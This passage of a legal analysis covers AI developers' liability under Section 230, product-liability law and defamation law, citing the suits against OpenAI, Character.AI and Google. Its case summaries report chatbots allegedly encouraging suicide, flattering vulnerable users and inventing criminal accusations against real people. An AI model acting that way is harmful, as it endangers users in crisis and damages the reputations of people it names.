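Suppose a developer faces 100 suits that Section 230 should bar, and trial judges mistakenly allow 20 of them to continue. If an appeal costs $150,000, appealing all 20 immediately costs $3 million. If the developer must first spend $2 million per case on discovery and trial, the total is $43 million, even if it wins every appeal. It could save money by settling each case for $1 million. After losing a trial, Meta asked a Los Angeles judge to overturn the jury's verdict under Section 230, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction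 Verdict*.

Higher legal bills give even a developer with a good Section 230 defense more reason to install a filter, because preventing an injury also prevents the lawsuit. But a small company might respond by dropping a feature it could have made safer.

### Could safety training forfeit protection?

A newly trained model imitates all kinds of writing, including threats and instructions for self-harm. To make it safer, developers hire people to write examples of good answers and to rate the model's own answers, then train it further on the results. Henderson and colleagues argue that this work weakens a Section 230 defense, because a company looks more like an author when it pays people to write examples and decides what counts as a good answer. Ratings from ordinary users might not weaken the defense, but users can also teach a model to behave badly.

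They conclude that a developer that ignores the problem may keep its protection, while one that tries to fix it may lose it. That would recreate the Prodigy problem for AI. Some judges have used language that supports this concern. Safety training certainly shapes content, and in a 2025 case about the data broker LiveRamp, a California judge wrote that the law does not protect a defendant that "contributes to or shapes the content at issue," according to *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog.

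Under the *Roommates.com* test, which turns on whether the developer contributed to what makes the text unlawful, a developer has a good argument that safety training does not forfeit protection. Training a model to avoid false accusations does not make a remaining accusation false. If the model would have been protected without the training, the developer can say that the training is more like correcting a user's spelling than deleting the word "not" from a user's sentence. This argument is weaker under *Anderson*, where the selection itself can count as the company's speech.

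Henderson and colleagues propose closing the gap by reading (c)(2) broadly, so that a developer who would otherwise be protected could not become liable by trying in good faith to remove false speech. But (c)(2) refers to restricting access to material, and they doubt that it extends to new messages written by the company. Volokh and another law professor, Adam Candeub, favor a narrower reading of "otherwise objectionable" that might exclude defamation.

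A developer's own publications may also count against it. Many developers release a system card with each model, describing its tests, safeguards and remaining risks. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* discusses the insurer Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI over legal advice from ChatGPT. It argues that a company will struggle to present itself as neutral if it publishes in detail how it filters and aligns its model's answers.

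A system card is good evidence that the developer influenced the output, so it would undermine any claim that only the user and the training data were responsible. But Section 230(c)(1) doesn't require neutrality. Congress wrote it for services like Prodigy that openly enforced their own standards. A card describing how the developer trained its model to refuse requests for legal advice would not show that the developer contributed to the bad advice that got through. The card would hurt the developer's defense more if it described a choice that made the harm more likely, such as rewarding confident answers over accurate ones. Keeping the card secret might not help much, since a plaintiff could request the underlying records in discovery.

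### Does a developer have any protection to lose?

If a chatbot's composed answers were never protected, safety training cannot forfeit anything. Suppose a court would accept the Section 230 defense with probability s if the developer did no safety training, and would always reject it if the developer did. Let q be the chance that a harm leads to payment when the defense fails. Without the training, expected liability is (1 − s)·p·q·D. If the training prevents a share r of the harms, expected liability becomes (1 − r)·p·q·D. The training therefore lowers expected liability if

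**r > s**

The training has to prevent a larger share of harms than the chance of protection it gives up. Suppose expected liability would be $100 million with no protection, and the training halves it to $50 million by preventing half the harms. If s is 10 percent, an untrained model's expected liability is $90 million, so training saves $40 million before counting its own cost. If s is 80 percent, the untrained model's expected liability is only $20 million, and training raises it by $30 million.

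The views of the law's authors and the *Bouck* ruling both suggest that s is low for text a model composes itself. The August 2026 ruling also makes the protection less valuable, because a developer might have to pay for a trial before benefiting from it. Few customers would want an untrained model anyway. The Prodigy problem is therefore probably a minor concern for developers of general chatbots, although a Supreme Court ruling that protected AI-written text could change that.

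The problem is more serious for products that resemble search engines. A tool that only quotes websites has a good chance of protection, but its developer could lose some of that protection by having a model rewrite the quotations to remove dangerous advice. The developer might therefore leave the dangerous advice in.

Copyright law gives that developer the opposite incentive. Henderson and colleagues note that relying closely on particular sources strengthens a Section 230 defense but weakens a fair use defense. The developer of a news tool that quotes whole paragraphs may avoid liability for a libel in an article but still owe the publisher for copying the text.

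## What do the injury and death suits require of developers?

Even if Section 230 does not protect a chatbot's answers, a developer owes nothing for an injury unless the plaintiff proves a claim, usually under state law. Most plaintiffs in the injury and death suits argue that the developer designed a dangerous product and failed to warn people about it. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a typical example, makes each accusation under both strict liability and negligence. No jury appears to have decided such a claim against a chatbot developer yet, so the best guides are general product liability law, a few early rulings and the trials of social media companies.

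### Design defect and failure to warn

Suppose a 15-year-old uses a chatbot for homework and begins to confide in it. Over two months, he writes several times that he wants to die. Each time, the chatbot gives him a crisis line number and continues the conversation. It tells him it understands him better than his family does, and it helps him write a farewell letter. He attempts suicide and survives with serious injuries, and his parents sue.

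Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect in foreseeable use. The parents would say that nobody expects a homework tool to help a child write a farewell letter, and jurors could judge that from their own experience. But California courts reserve this test for products whose safety ordinary people can assess, and the developer would reply that few people know how safe a language model can be.

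Under the risk-benefit test, jurors decide whether the benefits of the design outweigh its dangers. They consider how likely and how serious the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what users would have lost. In California, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the developer has to prove that the benefits were greater.

The parents might propose a cutoff that ends the conversation and offers to connect the user to a person after repeated signs of suicidal intent. Suppose this would prevent 12 serious injuries a year, which the jury values at $10 million each, and would cost $15 million to run. It would also wrongly interrupt harmless conversations with some novelists, nurses and grieving relatives. If there are 2 million such interruptions and each costs the user $5, the total cost is $25 million against a benefit of $120 million,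 and the design without the cutoff is defective. If there are 40 million, the total cost is $215 million and the design without the cutoff is not defective. The developer could also argue that some suicidal users would be worse off if the chatbot stopped talking to them. The outcome might therefore depend on measurements of false alarms and of what happens after a cutoff.

Many states require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, one that was practical at the time and would have prevented or reduced the harm. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that language models may not fit this requirement. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. An engineer can still add a cutoff or an age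 check around a model without explaining its word choices. But it is much harder to prove that a less flattering model would have prevented the injury, because retraining changes many answers at once.

A failure-to-warn claim concerns dangers that the developer knew or should have known about and that users would not recognize. The parents would argue that they would have limited their son's use if they had known that long conversations could deepen a crisis. They would not have learned this from a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. Warnings are easy to add, but courts generally do not excuse a developer for warning about a danger that it could reasonably have designed out.

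A developer can defeat a strict liability claim over a chatbot's design by showing that the design was a reasonable compromise. But if the chatbot was unreasonably dangerous, the developer might still be strictly liable even if it tested carefully enough to defeat a negligence claim.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, alleging that he had become addicted to the app and attached to characters from *Game of Thrones*. In the last exchange in her complaint, he asked a character what would happen if he came home right away, and the character urged him to. Neither message mentioned suicide, so a filter that checked each message separately would probably have allowed both.

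In *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to proceed on May 21, 2025. For that ruling, she assumed that Garcia's allegations were true.

The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit because users have a right to receive the characters' words. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's words as speech so early in the case. The defendants had compared their characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained why words assembled by a language model express anything. Conway also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's doubts about whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to an AI system.

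FIRE, a free speech group, objected in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that Conway had ignored the developer's own expression. It argued that developers make expressive decisions when they code, train and adjust a model, and that the output reflects those decisions. If FIRE is right, safety training helps a developer's First Amendment defense but hurts its Section 230 defense, because the more a developer shapes its model's answers, the more they look like the developer's own speech.

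Conway held that Character.AI is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app," but not so far as they arise from "ideas or expressions within the app." Commentators disagree about what she decided. The legal news service Mealey's (2025) reported a ruling that an AI chatbot is a product under Florida law and that its output is not protected speech. Slides from George Mason University (2026) say only that Character.AI "may be considered" a product.

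Garcia had complained about content, namely sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, and about the app's design. She said the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects." She did not apply the consumer expectations or risk-benefit test, so developers cannot tell from her order how safe a chatbot has to be.

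The distinction between design and content comes partly from cases about books, games and websites, where courts can often separate the words from the product that delivers them. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, because training a model is a design decision that determines what it writes. A court could treat a chatbot's tendency to flatter users as a design defect or as protected speech. Age checks and reporting tools are more clearly matters of design, so plaintiffs can more easily challenge their absence.

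Conway also held that Character Technologies owed users a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. She noted that under Florida law, a plaintiff who did not read a product's warnings, or already knew the danger, cannot blame a missing warning. But it was enough for Garcia's complaint to allege that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the danger, without also showing that she usually obeyed warnings.

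Google also remained in the case. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied technology and computing for the app, and that its employees had studied the dangers of an earlier model. Conway found that this research could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective.

No appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning. She refused to certify an immediate appeal in July 2025, and in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

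### The suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT coached their son in planning his suicide, Fortune (2025) reports. More families and users sued that November.

California allows one judge to coordinate similar cases from different counties. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted coordination of 12 suits, including the Raines', on February 3, 2026, as proceeding number 5431. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines, who had sued before most of the others, opposed it. Coordination can spare a defendant from repeating discovery in a dozen courts, but it can also delay the earliest cases. Murphy paused all 12 suits until a judge was assigned to them.

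The lawyers who requested coordination described eight of the cases, five of which involve the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The lawyers allege that OpenAI fostered dependency by giving ChatGPT a lasting memory for intimate details, human-like displays of empathy and a tendency to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy. They also object that ChatGPT pushed users to keep talking and was available at any hour.

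The proceeding had grown to 33 suits by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The central question of whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible was still open when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* the same day.

| Suit | Court | Harm alleged | Latest reported step |
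|---|---|---|---|
| *Raine* and others | California state court | Suicides, delusions and a killing | 33 coordinated suits by December 1, 2026 |
| *Lyons* | Federal court in San Francisco | Suicide of a man who had killed his mother | Judge refused to dismiss or pause the suit, April 13, 2026 |
| *Joshi* | Federal court in Florida | Florida State University shooting | OpenAI moved to dismiss |
| *Jane Doe* | California state court | Stalking by a ChatGPT user | Temporary order to keep his account locked, April 13, 2026 |
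| Florida and eight other states | State courts | Deceptive safety claims and harm to children | Filed in June and on October 14, 2026 |

The *Lyons* case concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his belief that she was trying to kill him. Her estate filed a separate suit in state court, now part of the coordinated proceeding, seeking damages and an order requiring OpenAI to install safeguards.

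OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the son's case because of the mother's. Judge Richard Seeborg refused, and Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that he ruled only on the overlap between the two cases. He pointed out that a company may know that its product could lead a user to self-harm without knowing that it could lead one to attack someone else. A developer that tests only for suicide risk may therefore still face a claim that it should have known about the risk of violence.

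The plaintiff in the Florida State University case is suing over a shooting by a ChatGPT user in April 2025. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the complaint includes a claim of negligent entrustment. This rule makes someone liable, for example, for lending a car to a driver they know is drunk. The woman in Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) makes the same claim over an ex-boyfriend who allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her. Within days of her filing, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order required a specific safety measure before anyone had proved OpenAI was at fault.

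Other suits concern dangers that have little to do with mental health. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A self-harm classifier would probably not flag a question about a prescription.

### OpenAI's defenses

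OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings in the coordinated cases. Courts have usually treated software as a service, and it is unclear whether they will extend strict product liability to language models, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). In 2023 a California judge described Facebook as more like a service than a product. But in 2022 a Florida judge treated Lyft's app as a product in a suit alleging that the app distracted a Lyft driver who hit the plaintiff.

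If a court accepted OpenAI's description, OpenAI would defeat only the strict liability claims, because a service provider can still be liable for negligence. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* therefore goes too far in predicting that the description will be "dispositive" if accepted.

Causation is probably OpenAI's strongest defense in many of the suicide cases. In November 2025 the company answered the Raines' complaint by saying that a full reading of their son's chats shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

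ChatGPT has so many users that a death after a conversation is, by itself, weak evidence that ChatGPT caused it. The plaintiffs' lawyers cite 67.7 million weekly users in the United States. If those users died by suicide at about the national rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, more than 9,000 of them would do so each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. A plaintiff therefore needs evidence about the particular person. The chat logs can provide it in unusual detail because they record what the user said before and after each answer. They may also support the defense, as OpenAI says the Raine logs do.

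OpenAI has also argued that Raine misused ChatGPT. Its terms prohibit minors from using the chatbot without a parent's consent and prohibit anyone from using it for self-harm. This defense is weaker if the misuse was foreseeable, for example because the developer knew that teenagers ignore its terms. Misuse may still reduce an award, because many states divide responsibility between the parties.

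In the shooting case, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Courts are generally reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime. If the gunman's questions looked like those of a student or a hunter, stopping him would have meant refusing many harmless users too. The plaintiff's case would be stronger if she could show that his conversations revealed the plan. It may matter less that she was not a ChatGPT user, because Florida has long allowed bystanders to sue over defective products.

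The same argument would be weaker in the stalking case if OpenAI knew that the user was dangerous. But if liability depends on actual knowledge, a developer can lower its legal risk by not looking for dangerous conversations. Negligence law limits that advantage because a developer can also be liable for dangers that a careful company would have discovered.

### The state attorneys general

Florida's Attorney General filed a complaint against OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's deceptive practices law and common law, which is made by judges. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated suits.

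According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were not. Their examples include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. They say OpenAI made its products falsely appear safe by rating its app as suitable for 12- and 13-year-olds and by promising more computing power for safety research than it delivered. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent and tested new models too little before releasing them. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

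A state suing over deception generally does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, so OpenAI loses its best defense in the suicide cases. That raises q, the chance that a harm leads to payment. But a deception claim depends on a difference between what a company promised and what it did. A developer can avoid such a claim by making its product safer or by promising less, and promising less is usually cheaper. The claims over children's data and testing are harder to avoid by promising less.

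### The verdicts against Meta and YouTube

Juries have already heard similar claims against social media companies. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a suit by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million, half of it as punishment, and assigned 70 percent to Meta and the rest to YouTube. The day before, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children.

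In the Los Angeles case, the companies tried to avoid trial by relying on Section 230. The judge rejected that argument in November 2025 and sent three cases to juries, as Atkins reports in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (2025). The jurors could hold the companies liable for features such as endless scrolling and autoplaying videos, but not for other people's posts and videos. A federal judge handling related cases took a similar approach in 2023, examining each feature separately instead of deciding whether a whole platform was a product.

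Plaintiffs suing a chatbot developer can copy this strategy by focusing on the chatbot's memory, human mannerisms and lack of a cutoff. They may also have an advantage because the developer's own model wrote the words they complain about. The developer can still argue that those words are protected speech.

The size of the awards affects which harms a developer has most reason to prevent. If each of the 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI ended in a $6 million award, the total would be $198 million, little more than half of what Meta owes in New Mexico alone. Awards for deaths could be much higher. But state penalties can add up across thousands of violations, so a company might reduce its expected liability more by correcting its advertising than by preventing a few injuries.

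Even after the verdicts, not everyone affected by a platform can recover damages. A California appeals court has refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Causation also remains in dispute. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that, before another round of trials, the companies and the teenagers suing them argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes.

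### Would the missing safeguards have helped?

The Raines have asked the court to order OpenAI to verify users' ages, provide parental controls and automatically end conversations about suicide methods. They and other plaintiffs also say OpenAI rushed the testing of GPT-4o, the model that many of the users in these suits were talking to.

A cutoff that ends dangerous conversations would probably help a developer most under the design tests, because it reduces the danger directly. If the developer already has one, the plaintiff has a narrower complaint, such as that the cutoff came too late, and the developer could defend its threshold with data on false alarms. A developer without a cutoff has to argue that no cutoff would have been worth having.

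Crisis referrals give a developer less legal protection. If ChatGPT referred Raine to help more than 100 times, that supports OpenAI's argument on causation and shows that the company had built some protection. But a jury could also conclude that the system detected the danger each time and continued the conversation. In the invented example of the 15-year-old, giving the crisis line number does little to excuse helping with the farewell letter.

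Age checks would help against claims like Garcia's, since Conway treated their absence as a matter of design. But three of the five people who died in the first group of OpenAI cases were adults. An age check also does little unless the developer then changes what minors can do. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, says ChatGPT drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. According to KQED, his father counted the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" 32 times in three sessions. A self-harm filter might not flag those words. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, argues that developing minds are not equipped for the product at all. Only keeping minors away or greatly restricting their conversations would fully answer that complaint.

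Longer testing is direct evidence of reasonable care in a negligence case. Under strict liability, it helps the developer only if it led to a safer product or produced data that justify the design.

A safeguard can also create a duty. Lines's complaint includes a claim of negligent undertaking, which applies when someone volunteers to protect others and does it carelessly. The volunteer is generally liable only if the effort increased the danger or if people relied on it. If a developer promises to alert parents when a child mentions suicide and the alert fails, the parents can say that they would have watched their child more closely without the promise. A developer can reduce this risk by telling parents what the alert can miss.

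Whether an imperfect safeguard saves money can depend on how juries treat its failures. Suppose a developer expects 20 serious injuries a year, half of which lead to payments of $5 million, for an expected liability of $50 million. A cutoff that prevents 12 of them lowers expected liability however juries treat its failures, because even if all eight remaining injuries led to payments, the total would be $40 million. A weaker safeguard might prevent only two. If jurors see it as a sign of care and the chance of payment falls to 40 percent, expected liability drops to $36 million. If they see each failure as proof that the developer knew of the danger and the chance rises to 70 percent, expected liability is $63 million. The developer would then save money by leaving the safeguard out, although two more people would be hurt each year.

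## What do defamation cases say about warnings and error reduction?

The plaintiff in a defamation case may never have used the chatbot, and the complaint is about false statements it generated for other people. Many of these statements are hallucinations, the developers' term for claims that a model makes up. No developer has eliminated hallucinations, so it matters whether a court gives developers credit for reducing them, warning users about them, or correcting them after a complaint.

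### What a plaintiff has to prove

Defamation law varies by state. Judge Meghan Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists five elements under Delaware law:

1. The statement is defamatory, meaning that it would damage a person's reputation.
2. The defendant published it to a third party. One reader is enough.
3. The statement refers to the plaintiff.
4. The third party would understand that it is defamatory.
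5. The plaintiff suffered an injury, although for some serious accusations Delaware does not require proof of a financial loss.

The plaintiff must also prove fault. A private person generally has to show that the publisher was at least negligent in checking the facts. A public figure has to show "actual malice," which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term has little to do with spite. The Supreme Court requires clear and convincing evidence of actual malice, a higher standard than in most civil cases. If the publisher is a company, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had that state of mind.

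Actual malice is hard to apply to chatbots because it depends on state of mind. At a newspaper, a lawyer can ask the reporter who wrote a sentence, and the editor who probably read it, what they knew. Nobody at the developer sees a chatbot's sentence before the user does, and the model has no state of mind that the law recognizes. The developer's employees know that the model will make some false statements, but they rarely know which ones. If that general knowledge were enough for actual malice, nearly every hallucination about a public figure would qualify. But if employees had to know about the particular error, a public figure could almost never win a case over its first occurrence.

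### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT wrote that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, doubted the accusation and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was fictional.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In January 2024 the court refused to dismiss the case, even though OpenAI had cited the warnings in its terms of use, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024). On May 19, 2025, after discovery, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

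Cason first held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, he had seen its repeated disclaimers, and the lawsuit was newer than the model's training data. The answer itself also contained warnings and contradictions, as Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes.

The second ground was that Walters had not shown fault, because he had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. According to the ABA Journal, his lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason replied that this would be strict liability, because a developer would have to pay for every mistake "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors." OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to prevent such errors were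 "industry-leading." Cason also found no actual malice, relying on those efforts and on the warnings.

Walters also lost on damages. He admitted that he had suffered no actual loss, and he could not seek punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

The court directly credited a developer's safety work, which is rare. In the developer's calculation, reducing errors lowered both the chance of harm (p) and the chance of payment (q). But a Georgia trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts. Each of the three grounds was enough to end the case, so a later judge could treat the finding on OpenAI's care as unnecessary to the result. Walters also never challenged OpenAI's expert. A plaintiff with their own expert might show that a rival's model made fewer errors, or that an inexpensive check would have caught the error in question.

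*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, raises another problem with judging care by industry practice. OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard, and so will probably always meet it, while a smaller developer may not be able to afford the same work.

### Starbuck v. Google

Conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in Delaware for $15 million in October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. He lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly made between August and October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true. In the latest ruling, on July 24, 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss the suit.

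Both sides accept for now that Starbuck is a public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. Part of his evidence is output from one of Google's own AI tools. He alleges that the output included admissions that the tool had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to rely on a tool that he says constantly fabricates information. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not assume, before discovery, that the tool's output was always false.

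The theory will probably fail unless Google's own records support it. A language model writes about itself the same way it writes about anything else, so a leading question can produce false statements about the model's design as easily as false accusations against a person. If courts accepted such statements as proof, developers could train their models not to discuss their own design, which would be easy but would not help the people their models defame.

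Starbuck's complaints to Google are better evidence. He posted about the problem on X in December 2023 and February 2024, tagging Google and some of its senior staff. A Google employee who had corresponded with him wrote that she had tried to help and failed. Google's legal department then received letters from him dated July 31 and August 12, 2025, and the earliest of the 22 statements is from August 14. If the responsible employees ignored letters describing the same accusations, they may have known that the statements were false. But Adams had not seen the letters. Google says the suit mostly concerns errors by its earlier chatbot, Bard, and that it addressed them in 2023.

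The ruling does not show that Starbuck is likely to win, because Delaware judges ask only whether a plaintiff could possibly succeed, an even lower bar than the federal plausibility test. Adams also postponed deciding the effect of Google's disclaimers, because she had no evidence of what they said or who saw them. She distinguished the Georgia case partly because Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known about the error in advance.

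Notice is also central to a federal suit in Illinois by James Keene, an author who says he is a former FBI operative. A judge let part of the suit proceed in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene's amended complaint, filed on October 14, alleges that Google kept publishing false claims about him, including that he was serving a life sentence, long after he had reported them.

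### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota company that installs solar panels, sued Google in state court in March 2025. The company alleges that AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results, reported that the state's attorney general had sued it over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued Wolf River, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*.

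Wolf River appears to be a private plaintiff with provable losses, which makes its case much stronger than earlier ones, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). If a court agrees that Wolf River is not a public figure, the company will probably need to prove only negligence. It says it lost $24.7 million in 2024 and has estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. One customer allegedly canceled a $150,000 contract even after Wolf River's chief executive explained that Google's claims were false.

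In the latest reported ruling, on January 9, 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it to federal court. No judge has yet decided whether Google was careless.

### The Munich injunction

The Munich Regional Court took a different approach on May 28, 2026, in case 26 O 869/26. Two related publishing companies had complained about AI Overviews that appeared when someone searched for their online shop with the German word for "scam," which Google's autocomplete suggested. The overviews began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, bills for phone calls that never happened, and frequent name changes. The first source the overviews cited was a law firm's warning about a different business.

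LG München I (2026) held that Google's AI overviews were Google's own statements. The AI had summarized the search results in its own words and added claims that none of the linked pages contained. Under the German rule that the court applied, a company responsible for an unlawful statement must stop making it even if the company was not at fault, so Google could not win by proving that it had been careful.

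Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a publisher is responsible for a false statement even if readers could have checked it. German courts apply the same rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the headline. The court added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to verify it.

German law normally requires a search engine to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. The court declined to extend that protection to AI Overviews. Google could check its summary against the pages behind it, and no website had made the false accusation, so the victims had nobody else to sue. The court suggested that a duty to check might begin only when someone complains, but it did not need to decide this because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form, and a similar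 overview still appeared eight days later.

By the time of the ruling, Google was showing a different overview, which told users not to confuse the shop with the dubious business. This was not enough, because Google had made no binding promise to keep the old claims from returning and could not guarantee that they wouldn't. The court issued a preliminary injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, but awarded no damages and rejected a few of the publishers' requests. Google said it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*).

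### What each approach rewards

| Approach | Example | What helps the developer | Which errors it has little legal reason to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | *Walters* | Reducing errors in general and warning users | Those that remain after reasonable care |
| Knowledge after notice | *Starbuck*, if his theory succeeds | Correcting reported errors quickly | Those that nobody reports |
| Responsibility without fault | Munich | Preventing the statement or keeping it from returning | Those whose victims are unlikely to sue |

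The reasonable-care approach gives a developer the clearest reason to spend money on making the whole model more accurate, provided that judges closely examine the developer's work to reduce errors. Under this approach, people harmed by the errors that remain receive no compensation.

A notice rule is easier to follow, but it protects only people who discover what a chatbot says about them. It may also tempt a developer to make complaining difficult so that its employees know less. Adams's ruling reduces that temptation because she would not assume that letters to the legal department failed to reach the responsible people. Correcting a model is also harder than correcting an article. Starbuck's list includes many different accusations, so a filter that blocked one sentence would have missed most of them. Refusing to answer any question about him would work better, but users would lose accurate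 answers about him and perhaps about other people with the same name.

The German approach makes a similar retreat more attractive because developers can avoid liability by avoiding a subject, but not by taking care. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, predicts that search tools will stop naming businesses that they might confuse with others. That would prevent some libels but also hide honest companies from customers.

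A developer's efforts to correct errors may still matter in Germany. The injunction covers specific claims, and a court can fine Google for repeating them only if Google was at fault. Damages would generally require fault too. A developer with good records of its corrections could therefore owe less, even though those records would not have prevented the injunction.

Before showing a summary, software could compare each accusation with the page cited for it and delete any that the page does not support. This safeguard would help under all three approaches. The Munich court found such a mismatch. Wolf River alleges that none of Google's cited sources contained the claims about it, and Keene makes the same complaint about a Wikipedia article. The check would be less useful for a chatbot that answers only from its training, and it would not catch a false accusation that appears in the source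 itself.

### Are disclaimers a cheap substitute for accuracy?

Cason's first ground could make warnings a complete defense. If a warning means that no reasonable reader takes an answer as fact, the plaintiff loses before the court considers how careful the developer was. According to Goldman's blog, such a rule would end this kind of lawsuit. But Cason was judging what one unusually well-informed reader would have believed, whereas Wolf River's customers allegedly believed what they read and canceled their contracts. Delaware law doesn't require proof that the reader believed the statement, so Google cannot rely on that part of the Georgia ruling in Delaware.

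In deciding whether OpenAI was at fault, Cason considered both its warnings and its work to reduce errors. Quinn Emanuel reads the ruling as protecting developers that do both, and AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that it encourages developers to be candid about errors and take reasonable care. Those readings are sensible, but they depend on later courts refusing to treat a warning alone as enough.

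Suppose a search tool makes 1,000 damaging false statements a year. Each costs its victim $50,000, and the developer has to pay that amount for one in ten, so its expected liability is $5 million. Checking summaries against their sources would cost $3 million a year and prevent 800 of the statements. If disclaimers have no legal effect, the check saves the developer more than it costs, because expected liability falls by $4 million. If a disclaimer defeats every claim, the check doesn't reduce liability at all, and victims keep losing $50 million a year if the developer skips it.

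Even a disclaimer that works only half the time could discourage a developer from paying for the check. Expected liability would fall to $2.5 million with the disclaimer alone and to $500,000 with both the disclaimer and the check, so the check would save $2 million but cost $3 million. A court that wants developers to pay for accuracy would therefore have to give disclaimers little weight unless the developer has also worked to reduce errors.

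## Does testing and record-keeping help or hurt a developer in court?

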